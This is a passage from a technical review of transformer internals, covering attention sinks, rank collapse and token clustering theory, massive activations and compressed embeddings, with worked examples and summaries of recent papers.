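If the sink points against w, the middle term is negative and shortens the output. In the heads of Llama-3.1-8B, ‖w‖ and z₁ · w were roughly constant, so the length of the output depended mainly on a. The output was shortest when a was well below 1, although one might expect the shortest output when all the attention is on the sink.

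A numerical example shows how much of this is due to opposition. Suppose the sink's projected value has length 0.2 and the other tokens' projected values have length 1. The sink's value has a cosine of −0.2 with each of the others, which have cosines of 0.2 with one another. If the remaining attention is spread evenly over many tokens, w has a length of about 0.45. The output is shortest, at 0.14, when the sink's weight is 0.75, compared with 0.20 when the sink gets all the attention. If the sink's value were at right angles to the others, the minimum would be 0.18, at a weight of 0.83. The output can therefore be shortest below full sink attention even when the sink doesn't oppose the other tokens, but opposition makes it shorter still.

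To test whether the sink's value vector affects the model's predictions, Cunningham and Muça Cirone gradually shrank it to zero in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, leaving the rest of each layer's computation unchanged. Perplexity on 128 texts of 1,024 tokens rose steadily as the vector shrank. This suggests that the sink is more than a place to put unneeded attention, because shortening its already short value vector should otherwise have had little effect.

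This is good evidence that sink values have some effect, at least in this model, but weaker evidence for suppression. When most tokens in most heads attend strongly to the sink, its value adds nearly the same vector to all of them, and later layers may rely on that vector whatever its direction. In one head, weak outputs also moved towards the shared direction of the other values once the sink's value was zero, but this is almost inevitable because the output is then a weighted average of those values alone.

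Both accounts could be right for different heads. A head with nearly all its attention on the sink adds little to the embedding, while a head with a moderate sink weight can use the sink to subtract the direction other tokens share. A more specific test would rotate the sink's value vector until it is orthogonal to the shared direction, keeping its length the same. If perplexity rose about as much as it did when the value shrank to zero, this would suggest that the value matters because it opposes the shared direction.

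## What happens to the embeddings when attention is applied layer after layer?

Repeated attention tends to turn token embeddings towards a shared direction, because each layer adds a weighted average of the tokens to every token. Theorems about simplified models show that, with enough layers, the embeddings become identical or gather into a few clusters. Trained transformers have far fewer layers than these theorems assume, and some of their components can slow or reverse the effect. The clearest measurements in trained models are of attention matrices. Some of these are close to rank one, but a low-rank attention matrix doesn't mean that the embeddings have collapsed.

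### Why averaging aligns tokens

In a layer without a skip connection, the head's output replaces each embedding. If two tokens have projected values equal to their embeddings, and each gives a weight of 0.6 to itself and 0.4 to the other, the difference between their embeddings shrinks to 0.2 times its old size.

Real layers add the average to the embedding instead. In the simplest case, every token attends equally to all tokens and adds their mean m to itself. The mean doubles, but the differences between tokens stay the same because every token receives the same vector. The spread relative to the mean therefore halves with each layer. For the vectors a = (1, 0), b = (0.8, 0.6) and c = (0, 1) from the earlier example, this gives:

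| Layers | Length of mean | Distance between a and c | Cosine between a and c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.61 | 1.41 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 3.21 | 1.41 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 6.42 | 1.41 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 25.7 | 1.41 | 0.998 |

After five layers, the token embeddings are as far apart as before but point in almost the same direction. If a and c were scaled to length 1, they would be only 0.06 apart.

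The value matrix can reverse the effect. If it flips the sign of every vector, one layer subtracts the mean from each token and leaves only the differences between tokens.

### Rank collapse in pure attention

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas proved in *Attention is Not All You Need* (2021) that the output of a network of attention layers without skip connections or MLPs approaches a rank-one matrix in which every token has the same embedding. For weights of bounded size, the convergence is doubly exponential in depth.

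A short calculation shows where this speed comes from. Write each embedding as the mean m plus a small deviation δᵢ. Leaving out the scaling, the attention score is

xᵢᵀMxⱼ = xᵢᵀMm + mᵀMδⱼ + δᵢᵀMδⱼ

The first term is the same throughout row i, so softmax cancels it. The second is the same in every row. Only the third makes two tokens attend differently, and it has two small deviations as factors. The difference between two tokens' outputs is the difference in their attention weights applied to the deviations δⱼ, which contribute a third small factor. If the deviations have size r, their size after one layer is therefore at most Cr³, where C depends on the layer's weight matrices. With C = 1 and r = 0.1, the bound is 10⁻³, 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻²⁷ after one, two and three layers. If Cr² exceeds 1 at the start, a bound of this form doesn't guarantee that the deviations shrink.

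A skip connection removes this mechanism, because each token keeps its own deviation and adds a vector that is nearly the same for every token. An MLP without a skip connection has a weaker effect, because it can stretch the deviations by some factor, but the cubic shrinking outweighs this once they are small enough.

### Tokens as particles on a sphere

A second line of theory keeps the skip connection and treats tokens as moving particles. Rigollet (2026), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, reviews this work, much of it by Geshkovski, Letrouit, Polyanskiy and Rigollet. Every token is a vector of length 1, depth becomes a continuous time t, and the query, key and value matrices are all the identity. Token i moves according to

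dxᵢ/dt = Pᵢ(Σⱼ αᵢⱼxⱼ), where αᵢⱼ = exp(β xᵢ · xⱼ) / Σₘ exp(β xᵢ · xₘ)

Pᵢ removes the component along xᵢ, which keeps the token on the sphere and stands in for normalisation. The number β sets how sharply attention favours similar tokens.

In three or more dimensions, and for any β ≥ 0, almost every starting arrangement of tokens ends in a single cluster. The proof uses an energy that increases as tokens align. Every resting state in which the tokens are not all at the same point is a saddle, so some small push leads away from it, and a random starting arrangement has zero probability of leading to a saddle. If all tokens start on one side of some plane through the origin, their distance from the final point also shrinks exponentially. Random starting points satisfy this condition almost surely when there are at least as many dimensions as tokens.

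The single cluster can take a very long time to form. With a large β, well-separated groups first contract internally, within a time proportional to β. They then stay apart for a time that grows exponentially with β before merging, starting with the closest pair. For two equal clusters at right angles, the cosine ρ between them grows at the rate 2w(1 − ρ²), where w is the total weight each token gives to the other cluster. At β = 1, w starts at 0.27, and the cosine reaches 0.1 in less than 0.2 units of time. At β = 9, w starts at about 0.0001, and the same change takes about 270 units. If each layer counts as one unit, a 32-layer model would end long before these clusters merged.

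In *Quantitative Clustering in Mean-Field Transformer Models*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) replaced the finite set of tokens with a continuous density. They proved that the density converges exponentially to one point if β is small and the average starting vector isn't zero. The guaranteed rate is slow, since the factor exp(−t/100) falls only to 0.73 over 32 units of time. For β of 100 or more, they constructed a resting state that isn't a single cluster, so the finite-token theorem doesn't carry over to every density.

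### When all pairs share one cosine

The equations become much simpler if every pair of tokens starts with the same cosine. By symmetry, all pairs then keep a common cosine ρ, and for n tokens the whole system reduces to

dρ/dt = 2e^(βρ)(1 − ρ)((n − 1)ρ + 1) / (e^β + (n − 1)e^(βρ))

With β = 0 and tokens that start at right angles, the solution is

ρ = (e^(2t) − 1) / (n + e^(2t) − 1)

For 1,000 tokens, the cosine ρ between embeddings is 0.29 at t = 3, 0.75 at t = 4 and 0.96 at t = 5. As ρ approaches 1, 1 − ρ shrinks like e^(−2t) for every β. Sharper attention delays this convergence but doesn't change its final rate.

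The placement of normalisation has a larger effect on that final rate. In GPT-2 and Llama, normalisation comes before attention, so the embeddings can grow in length. Once the tokens are nearly aligned, each unit of time adds about one unit of length, and the same attention output turns a vector of length t only 1/t as far as it would a unit vector. The gap ε = 1 − ρ then follows dε/dt = −2ε/t and shrinks like 1/t² instead of exponentially. At t = 30, ignoring constant factors, the gap is about 0.001, compared with 10⁻²⁶ under exponential decay. Rigollet takes this to explain why models with normalisation before attention make better use of depth.

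Long texts speed up the alignment because more tokens share the attention, which makes the weights more even. Rigollet describes a threshold at β = log n / (1 − ρ). Below it, one attention layer makes the outputs of all tokens parallel as n grows. Above it, each token attends almost entirely to itself, and the outputs keep the cosine ρ. At the threshold, the output cosine is 0.8 for ρ = 0.5. Some long-context systems, including Qwen, scale their attention with log n.

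### What the theory leaves out

| Part of a transformer | Treatment in the basic theories | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Skip connections | Absent from pure attention, present in the particle model | Preserve differences between tokens |
| MLPs | Absent | Can stretch or shrink differences |
| Normalisation | Absent from the calculation for pure attention, a sphere in the particle model | Sets how far each layer turns an embedding |
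| Causal mask | Absent | Leaves the first token with only itself to attend to |
| Position encoding | Absent | Lets equal embeddings attend to different tokens |
| Different weights in each layer | Fixed weights in the particle model | Can change the direction that attracts tokens |
| Finite depth | Unlimited depth | Can end the process while several clusters remain |

Once all tokens have become exactly identical, none of these parts can separate them, with or without a causal mask. Their attention weights may still differ because of position encoding, but a weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector, and the MLP maps equal inputs to equal outputs. Tokens can separate later only if small differences remain for the layers to amplify.

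*Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding* (Pham, Nguyen The and colleagues, 2025) allows more general weights but drops normalisation. The tokens' behaviour then depends heavily on the value matrix. If the query-key and value matrices are both the identity, distances between tokens never decrease, because each token moves up the slope of the same convex function. The token vectors can grow without limit, and in simulations they form a few groups moving in aligned directions. If the value matrix is minus the identity, all tokens shrink towards zero.

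They then trained models with constraints that generalise these two cases. The intermediate constraint mixes the two. Each result is an average over five runs, and lower values are better in the first two result columns.

| Constraint | Perplexity on WikiText-103 | Bits per character on EnWik8 | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.37 | 1.331 | 71.80% |
| Tokens shrink to zero | 33.05 | 1.350 | 71.34% |
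| Intermediate | 32.78 | 1.345 | 71.60% |
| Tokens grow apart | 32.07 | 1.324 | 71.96% |

The differences are small but have the same order in all three tests. "Convergence" here means shrinking to zero, so the results don't show that alignment is harmful. The best models had the constraint under which distances grow but directions can still form groups.

Pham and colleagues also found that lengths and distances grew faster with rotary position encoding than with added position vectors, in trained models from which they had removed normalisation and MLPs. Their rotary encoding adds a rotated term to an ordinary query-key product, whereas Llama rotates the whole query and key, so the result may not apply to Llama.

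### Causal attention and two clusters

With a causal mask, the first token attends only to itself, so in the particle model only the value matrix V moves it, according to dx₁/dt = P₁(Vx₁). If V is symmetric, the token turns towards the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue or its opposite. With V = diag(2, 1), for example, a token that starts slightly right of the vertical axis ends at (1, 0), and one slightly left of it ends at (−1, 0).

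Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet conjectured in 2024 that later tokens also end at one of these two points, for almost every starting position and any query and key matrices. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2026) partly resolves the conjecture and allows the weights to change with depth. Its proof adds one token at a time. If every earlier token has settled at one of the two points, the next token comes arbitrarily close to one of them again and again, except on a single path. The theorem as stated in the main text does not guarantee that the token settles there.

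The result requires a positive largest eigenvalue, and Nguyen and colleagues give a counterexample in which it is negative. It also requires a symmetric V whose eigenvectors don't change with depth, a special block form for the query-key matrix, and weights that approach fixed limits. Nguyen and colleagues think trained transformers are unlikely to meet these conditions exactly.

In one simulation, 64 tokens in two dimensions passed through 5,000 blocks with shared random weights and grouped-query attention (also used in Llama 3). The tokens tended to form two opposite clusters. Language models have far fewer blocks. If one did end in this state, its singular values would show it, but the mean cosine might not.

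### Can training undo the clustering?

All these theories fix the weights in advance or constrain them by assumption. In *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers*, Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi (2026) instead studied what happens when some of the weights are trained. They added random noise and an MLP to the model of particles on a sphere. Training adjusts the MLP in every layer to reduce a loss on the final token distribution, with a penalty on large weights, while attention stays fixed.

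In this analysis, the tokens go through three phases. Attention first gathers them near a clustered state, they stay there through most of the layers, and the MLPs can then move them away just before the output. The penalty explains why the MLPs act late. If an MLP pushes the tokens apart in the middle layers, attention pulls them back together before the end, so the push adds to the penalty with little effect on the output. A push in the last layers doesn't have time to fade.

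For a network of depth T with the best possible MLP weights, the theorem bounds how far the energy at depth t can be from that of the clustered state:

energy gap ≤ C(e^(−at) + e^(−a(T−t)))

With T = 100 and a = 0.1, the bound is about C at either end but only 0.013C in the middle. The tokens can therefore leave the cluster near the end, though the bound doesn't imply that they do. The proof that they leave applies only to a network after one training step, when the step is small and the loss favours a different arrangement.

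The theorem also assumes that the tokens start with some bias towards a clustered state, that the loss varies little compared with the weight penalty, and that attention has one strongest direction. In simulations with 64 particles in two dimensions, all 20 runs at the reference settings produced all three phases. Raising the depth from 40 to 120 lengthened the middle phase and left the length of the other two unchanged. Strong noise weakened the clustering. Isobe and colleagues didn't measure trained transformers.

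Their middle phase resembles the slow change in the middle layers of the trained models described earlier. But slow change alone doesn't show that tokens have clustered, since tokens can also move little while far apart.

### Attention matrices close to rank one

In an unmasked head with a zero query matrix, every token attends equally to all tokens, including itself. The attention matrix then has rank one, whatever the embeddings are. A skip connection can carry the differences between tokens through such a layer unchanged, so the embeddings can stay distinct even when the attention matrix has rank one.

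The embeddings can also have a low effective rank when the attention matrix has full rank. In *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention*, Gao, Yang and Chen (2026) studied an idealised model in which tokens can't attend to themselves and many small clusters can persist. Suppose 4,096 tokens form 2,048 pairs of identical vectors, and attention is sharp enough for each token to attend only to its partner. The attention matrix then has full rank. If the pairs are at right angles to one another, the participation ratio of the embeddings (a measure of effective rank) is 2,048. If different pairs have a cosine of 0.99, the ratio is about 1.02, although the attention matrix is the same.

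In *When Attention Collapses*, Sanyal, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) measured the rank of attention matrices in GPT-2 models. Using 100 sequences of 100 tokens, they counted how many singular directions each head needed to account for 90% of the sum of the squared singular values. They averaged this count over the sequences and took the highest average among the heads in each layer. In GPT-2 Medium, this value was about 1 in three of the last 12 of its 24 layers. They also report collapsed attention in newer models such as Llama 3 8B and Falcon-7B. They describe the 2021 theorem as a result about attention matrices, but its conclusion is about the embeddings.

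The paper interprets near-rank-one attention as almost uniform averaging. With a causal mask, however, an attention matrix has exact rank one only if every token gives all its attention to the first, which is a perfect attention sink. This is because the first row is 1 followed by zeros, and every other row must be a multiple of it that sums to 1. Uniform attention with a causal mask is not near rank one, since over 100 tokens the first singular direction accounts for only about half of the sum of the squared singular values. The paper's formula for attention has no mask, and its heatmaps omit the mask to make the patterns easier to see. If the measured ranks come from masked matrices, attention sinks are the more likely explanation.

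### Are these layers removable?

Sanyal and colleagues tested whether the collapsed layers had learned anything that other models could use. They split a 12-layer GPT-2 Small into three blocks of four layers and used each block to initialize a new four-layer model. The average rank was 8.4 for layers 1 to 4, 9.5 for layers 5 to 8 and 1.2 for layers 9 to 12. Models initialized from the last block trained about as well as models initialized randomly, while models initialized from the other two blocks trained better.

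This doesn't show that the original model could do without its last four layers. In the new model, those layers received the token vectors directly, which they had never done before. Layers 5 to 8 also moved and still transferred well, which weakens this objection, but the last four moved further from their original position.

In a second experiment, shallower models were built from the early layers of larger ones and trained further. Models with 16, 18 and 24 layers matched or improved on the validation loss of versions with 24, 36 and 48 layers, respectively. The 16-layer model needed three rounds of 100,000 training steps, with 12, 14 and then 16 layers, and it had no near-rank-one layers in its second half. On five benchmarks, a 16-layer model built this way from different training data averaged 48.1%, compared with 47.7% for the full model and 46.8% for a 16-layer model trained from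 scratch. The full models therefore had more layers than they needed to reach this loss, but the remaining layers may have learned during retraining to do what the missing layers did.

Low attention rank is an unreliable guide to which layers can be removed from a trained model, especially since a layer with collapsed attention still has a working MLP. Gromov et al. (2025) and Lad et al. (2025), both cited by Isobe et al., reported that pretrained models tolerate the removal of large blocks of interior layers, while interventions in the first and last layers do the most harm. Yet in GPT-2 Small, the near-rank-one layers include the last one.

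### Do embeddings cluster in trained models?

Rigollet reproduces one direct measurement, from ALBERT XLarge v2, a relative of BERT. The inner products between tokens concentrate more and more near 1 across layers 0, 5, 30 and 48. ALBERT reuses the same weights in every layer, which makes it unusually close to the particle model. It normally has 24 layers, so the results at layers 30 and 48 presumably come from applying those weights more times than the model does in training or ordinary use.

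Pham and colleagues also plotted token paths in two dimensions and found groups with similar directions in the later layers. They found these groups in both a constrained model with normalisation and MLPs and an unconstrained GPT-2. The plots don't show how tight the groups are in the full space.

The high cosine similarities between embeddings in GPT-2's last layer come mostly from a few large vector entries, so they aren't good evidence of clustering. If all tokens collapsed to the same final embedding, the model would predict the same next token at every position, which would make it useless as a language model. Intrinsic dimension doesn't measure how spread out the embeddings are, and a single very large vector can lower matrix entropy, so neither measure is enough to determine how far the tokens converge.

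## Why do attention sinks and compressed embeddings appear in the same layers?

In many language models, an early layer makes the first token's embedding hundreds or thousands of times longer than the others and points it in nearly the same direction for every text. The length lowers the layer's matrix entropy, and the fixed direction gives attention heads a stable target, so compression and attention sinks tend to begin together. They don't always, though. In Qwen3 8B, some prompts form a sink three layers before the first token's embedding becomes extremely long. Researchers disagree about why models learn sinks.

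### Three measurements that jump together

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured the matrix entropy of a text's tokens, the length of the first token's embedding, and the sink rate across the layers of Pythia 410M and 6.9B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 7B and BLOOM 1.7B. On about 7,500 maths word problems, the first token's length typically jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 within the first six layers. At the same depth, the entropy dropped into a compression valley and the sink rate rose to nearly 1. The curves were very similar for code, web text and competition maths.

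The extra length comes from massive activations, which are single entries of an embedding that are at least 1,000 times as large as typical entries. The layer where they appear depends on the model and not on the text. In Pythia 410M, they always appeared at layer 5. In three Pythia models, massive activations, attention sinks and compressed embeddings all developed early in training, by about step 1,000 of 143,000.

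Llama 3 70B, Qwen2 72B and GPT-OSS 120B showed the same pattern, but the evidence for these largest models is weaker because it comes from a single prompt.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also correlated the changes from one layer to the next. Changes in the length of the first token's embedding had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy (standard deviation across models 0.18) and 0.58 with changes in the sink rate one layer later (standard deviation 0.25). The one-layer delay makes sense because each layer computes its attention from the previous layer's embeddings. Llama 3 8B widened the spread considerably because its first token's embedding is very long in almost every layer, which leaves hardly any changes to correlate.

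The weaker correlation, between vector length and sink rate, is more informative. A large jump in one vector's length lowers the entropy almost automatically, but it doesn't necessarily change the sink rate.

*Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (Tai, 2025) reports a similar change in Evo-1-8k-base, a model trained on DNA. At layer 11, the effective rank of the model's embeddings collapsed and extreme activations appeared, increasingly on the first token.

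### How one long vector lowers the entropy

Let x₁ be the first token's embedding, and let

M = ‖x₁‖² and R = Σⱼ ‖xⱼ‖²

where the sum runs over all the other tokens. Since σ₁² is the largest sum of squared projections onto any line through the origin, any particular line provides a lower bound. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues use the line through x₁. The first token contributes its whole squared length M, and a token at angle θⱼ to it contributes ‖xⱼ‖² cos² θⱼ. This gives

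σ₁² ≥ M + Σⱼ ‖xⱼ‖² cos² θⱼ = M + αR

where α is the average of cos² θⱼ, weighted by squared length. It is 0 if all other tokens are at right angles to the first and 1 if they all lie on its line. The squared singular values add up to M + R, so the first direction's share of the total is at least

p = (M + αR) / (M + R)

For a given share, the entropy is highest when the other r − 1 directions divide the rest equally, where r is the number of directions. The entropy in nats therefore can't exceed

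H ≤ −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + (1 − p) ln(r − 1)

Suppose a text has 100 tokens, the first with length 1,000 and the other 99 with length 10. Then M is 1,000,000 and R is 9,900. Even with α = 0, the first direction has at least 99.0% of the total. The entropy is at most about 0.10 nats, compared with a maximum of ln 100, or about 4.6, so the effective rank is at most 1.11.

This result holds for any arrangement of the other 99 tokens, so the compression may reflect only the first token. The table compares three arrangements, each with and without the first token.

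| Arrangement of the other 99 tokens | Entropy with first token | Entropy without it | Effective rank without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at right angles to one another and to the first | 0.10 | 4.60 | 99 |
| All identical, at right angles to the first | 0.06 | 0 | 1 |
| All parallel to the first | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When the first token is included, the entropy is almost the same whether the other 99 tokens share no direction or are all copies of the same vector. Removing the first token makes the difference between the two cases visible in the entropy.

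In the middle layers of Pythia 410M, the measured entropy was almost equal to its upper bound. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues conclude that massive activations are the main cause of the compression. That conclusion is well supported for matrix entropy, but we can infer little about the other tokens from the close match. In the example, every possible arrangement gives an entropy between 0 and 0.10 nats, so all of them would appear to match the bound on a plot that extends to 4.6 nats.

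The theorem covers one token with a very large norm, but some models have several. With n of them, the same reasoning would limit the effective rank to roughly n.

Recalculating the entropy without the first token would be the most direct way to find out what remains, but Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues don't report this for unaltered models. Viswanathan and colleagues found high intrinsic dimension in the early to middle layers of Llama 3 8B, which suggests that the other tokens keep a rich local structure there.

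### From a long embedding to an attention sink

An attention head receives a normalised copy of the first token's embedding, so it can't respond directly to the embedding's length. Normalisation mostly preserves direction, so if one or two massive entries dominate the embedding, they also dominate the copy. The head's key matrix then produces nearly the same key for the first token of every text.

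*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* reports that the first token's keys are shorter than those of other tokens. Its high attention scores come from the angle between its key and the other tokens' queries. For example, a key of length 2 with a cosine of 0.8 to the query gets a higher score than a key of length 10 with a cosine of 0.1, because 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 and 10 × 0.1 = 1.

Length still matters indirectly, because a longer embedding has a more stable direction. Adding a vector of length 10 at right angles to an embedding of length 10 turns the embedding by 45 degrees, while adding the same vector at right angles to an embedding of length 1,000 turns it by about 0.6 degrees. Once the first token's embedding is very long, ordinary layer outputs can hardly change its direction.

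Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, traced the massive activation in Qwen3-4B to layer 7. It arises in three steps:

1. The normalisation before the MLP amplifies the first token much more than the others, because the token is strong in the entries with the largest learned scales.
2. The MLP amplifies it further, until it is hundreds of times larger than before.
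3. The residual stream carries the result through the later layers with little change.

Qwen3-4B has no special start-of-text token, so the first token is usually an ordinary word. Yet after layer 7, the first token's embedding pointed in nearly the same direction for texts from different tasks. The model therefore produces this direction itself instead of copying it from a fixed input vector.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested whether the massive activation causes both effects in Llama 3 8B by removing the first MLP's output to the first token and leaving the rest of the computation in place. The first token's vector then stayed at most twice as long as the others, instead of becoming at least 100 times as long. The sink rate, normally 0.85 to 1, fell to 0 in all layers, and the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02. In this model, attention sinks and compression therefore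 both depend on a single MLP output.

The units of these entropy values are unclear because the paper uses both "bits" and "normalised entropy" for the same kind of curve. If the values are in bits, 0.5 means an effective rank of only 1.4, so the embeddings would still be strongly compressed after the intervention. If 0.5 is a fraction of the maximum, the effective rank would be 10 for a text of 100 tokens. Either way, the deep valley disappeared once the first token had an ordinary length, which suggests that the other tokens don't form such a valley on their own.

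The intervention removes both the length and the direction that the MLP adds, so it can't separate their effects on the sink. In Pythia 410M, the researchers instead limited the size of the largest entry. Lower limits raised the entropy and generally weakened the sinks, but the sinks responded less predictably than the entropy did. In some cases, sinks persisted after the compression had gone. This fits the idea that compression depends on length and sinks depend on direction.

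Models also differ in how they reach this state. Ending the compression required removing MLP outputs in layers 3 and 4 of Qwen2 7B, and in layers 0 and 5 to 7 of Pythia 410M. Removing the output at only one stage weakened the compression without ending it. In Gemma 7B, all token vectors start out long and all but the first shrink, which leaves the first far longer than the rest.

### Mixing, compression and refinement

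Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose that language models process a text in three phases, marked by the appearance and later decline of massive activations.

| Phase | Approximate depth | Typical attention | First token compared with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing | 0–20% | Spread over many tokens | Similar length |
| Compression | 20–85% | Mostly on the first token | Often over 1,000 times as long |
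| Refinement | 85–100% | Often on the token itself or the one before | Less than 10 times as long |

The mixing score is based on the entropy of each token's attention weights, which is high when a token spreads its attention widely. The score was above 0.7 in the early layers and dropped to between 0.3 and 0.4 when the massive activation appeared. The phases vary in length, and in some models, including Llama 3 8B, the first lasts only about one layer. BLOOM, the only one of the six main models without rotary position encoding, returned to broad mixing near the output instead of focusing on nearby tokens.

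The lengths also largely explain why entropy becomes high again in the last phase. The first token's length stays level or falls, while the other tokens' lengths grow. If the first token in the earlier example had length 100 instead of 1,000 and the other 99 tokens stayed the same, the upper bound on the entropy would rise from 0.10 to 2.98 nats, which allows an effective rank of about 20.

The phases are meant to explain why different tasks work best at different depths. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues applied each model's output matrix to its intermediate embeddings to see which token the model would predict next at that depth. Perplexity on Wikipedia text fell from over 10,000 in the early layers to between 10 and 25 at the end. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions mostly stayed flat until 40 to 60% of the depth and then rose, but linear classifiers trained on the embeddings for the same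 questions did best at 25 to 75% of the depth. Results on 32 embedding tasks also peaked in that range.

These results support the idea that the function of layers changes with depth, but they don't show that compression makes the middle layers useful. Low entropy caused by one token doesn't mean that the other tokens have discarded irrelevant information, and the middle layers of BERT and Mamba have the same advantage without a large drop in entropy. A more direct test would be to remove the massive activation and check whether the middle layers lose their advantage on embedding tasks.

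Sinks also vary more between texts than massive activations do. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues compared the texts with the strongest and weakest sinks among 20,000 educational web pages. Mixing in the early layers of Pythia 410M was almost the same for both, but sink strength in the middle layers differed clearly. The massive activation may make a sink possible without determining how strongly each head uses the sink.

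### Sinks that form before the massive activation

*Before Attention Sinks Form* (Yang and Song, 2026) examines whether the embeddings change before a sink appears. Yang and Song counted a sink as formed at the first layer where at least half the heads gave the first token an average weight above 0.3, counting only attention from the 17th token onwards. Their main comparison used 50 prompts of 64 tokens for each of four models: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B, GLM-4-32B and GLM-Z1-32B.

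A predictor of sink formation could succeed just by recognising the layer, since sinks tend to form at a typical depth. Yang and Song therefore compared prompts only within the same model and layer. They first used current attention weights as predictors, then added features of the singular values, such as entropy, effective rank and the first direction's share. Average precision measures how well the predictions rank prompts that are about to form a sink above the others, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

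For sinks that formed one layer later, the singular-value features raised average precision from 0.857 to 0.913, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.028 to 0.087 for the gain. When Yang and Song scored each group of prompts from the same model and layer separately, the features added 0.107 for sinks within the next two layers, 0.053 within three, and nothing within four, so the signal is clearest shortly before the sink forms. Shuffling the features among prompts at the same layer removed the benefit, so the signal is specific to each prompt.

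The pooled result doesn't establish the effect in each model. For sinks one layer ahead, all four single-model confidence intervals included zero, and the estimate for Qwen3 was negative. A larger Qwen3 test on 500 new prompts gave a gain of 0.232 for sinks exactly two layers ahead, but Yang and Song had already examined 128 of those prompts. On the other 372, the gain was 0.102, with an interval from −0.035 to 0.223.

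The comparison also requires prompts whose sinks form at different depths, which are unavailable in many settings. In Llama 3.1 8B, sinks were already present at the first measured layer. With Qwen3 prompts of 256 tokens, 499 of 500 sinks formed at layer 7. The features may therefore predict when sinks form only in some models and for short texts.

The timing in Qwen3-8B challenges the idea that every sink needs a massive activation first. Among the 50 short prompts, 10 formed a sink at layer 3 and 40 at layer 7. In both groups, the largest entry first exceeded 10,000 times the median at layer 6, and any cut-off from 2,000 to 20,000 times gave the same layer. The massive activation came one layer before the later sinks, as Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues would expect, but three layers after the early ones.

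This doesn't rule out a role for smaller outliers, which were detected in earlier layers when the cut-off was lower. Shi and colleagues also saw a sink in layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, where attention runs before the MLP creates the massive activation. They suggest that the first token's direction had already become rigid. If so, the token's vector can develop a direction suitable for a sink before it grows long enough to cause strong compression.

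Yang and Song also tested whether the singular values only reflect one large entry. Much of the predictive gain remained when they controlled for the largest activation and for how concentrated the activations were. Almost all of it disappeared when they controlled for a broader set of 18 measurements from across the layer. The singular values therefore seem to summarise a wider change in the model's internal state.

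### What happens when only the singular values change?

To test for a causal effect, Yang and Song edited the embeddings after a layer had computed its attention. They subtracted the mean embedding, changed the leading singular values, and rebuilt the matrix with the same singular vectors and total squared length. This scales every token's component along a given singular direction by the same factor. For example, if a token has equal components along two of these directions, stretching one by 10% and shrinking the other by 10% turns its embedding by about 6 degrees. This turn can still affect later heads after normalisation.

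The edit follows a pattern learned from differences between prompts. For Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1, the pattern points from embeddings far from forming a sink towards embeddings close to forming one. For GPT-OSS, it points from prompts with weak later sinks towards prompts with strong ones. Each result below is the difference in later sink strength between an edit along this pattern and an equally large edit in the opposite direction. The p-values come from comparisons with random edits of the same size.

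| Model | Size of edit relative to embeddings | Difference in later sink strength | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5% | −0.008 | 0.031 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 2.5% | −0.015 | 0.031 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2.5% | +0.056 | 0.046 |

Even when singular values predict a sink, moving them towards the predictive values may not strengthen later sinks. In Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1, moving the singular values towards those of a prompt about to form a sink weakened later sinks. In GPT-OSS, moving them towards those of prompts with strong sinks strengthened later sinks. No single change in the singular values leads to a sink in every model.

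The effects are also modest. The learned edit's effect on GPT-OSS was in the same direction on all 30 new prompts, but it was only just outside the range of −0.055 to +0.055 that contained 95% of the effects of random edits. Randomly disturbing the singular values can evidently change sinks almost as much.

In Qwen2.5, the edit lowered the next layer's attention to the first token by 0.021 on average, with a drop in 48 of 50 prompts. In nearly all cases where this attention weight fell, the first token's score also fell relative to the highest score among the other tokens. The edit therefore works by changing the match between queries and keys, as the attention formula requires.

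Singular values alone don't determine that match, because they don't specify the corresponding directions. Two sets of embeddings can therefore have similar singular values and still produce different attention. When Yang and Song edited GPT-OSS one or two layers earlier, 96 to 100% of the intended change in the singular values survived to the original layer. But the intervening layers had rotated the change in the embeddings, and its effect on the next layer's attention nearly vanished or reversed.

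### Why would a model learn attention sinks?

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that sinks protect a model from over-mixing, where repeated attention makes the embeddings too similar. If a sink takes 80% of each token's attention and the other weights keep their proportions, a direct connection between two ordinary tokens keeps 20% of its strength. An influence that passes through two such connections keeps 4%.

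Their theorem makes a similar argument for whole networks. It gives an upper bound on how much a small change in one token can affect another token's final embedding, using the sum of the products of attention weights along all routes between them. The calculation treats the weights as fixed, although changing a token would normally change them too.

Barbero and colleagues tested the idea in Gemma 7B by replacing one word with a similar one, such as "greatest" with "best". Removing the special token at the start of the text made the change spread much further through the embeddings and made attention more even. This is what we would expect from over-mixing, although removing a token that Gemma normally receives could also disrupt the model in other ways.

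The over-mixing account also predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts, because both allow more mixing. Barbero and colleagues report evidence for both predictions from the Llama 3.1 family and from models they trained themselves. In Llama 3.1 405B, about 80% of the heads formed strong sinks. Over-mixing explains why sinks are useful and why they grow with scale, but not why a massive activation appears in a particular layer or why some Qwen3 prompts form sinks earlier than others.

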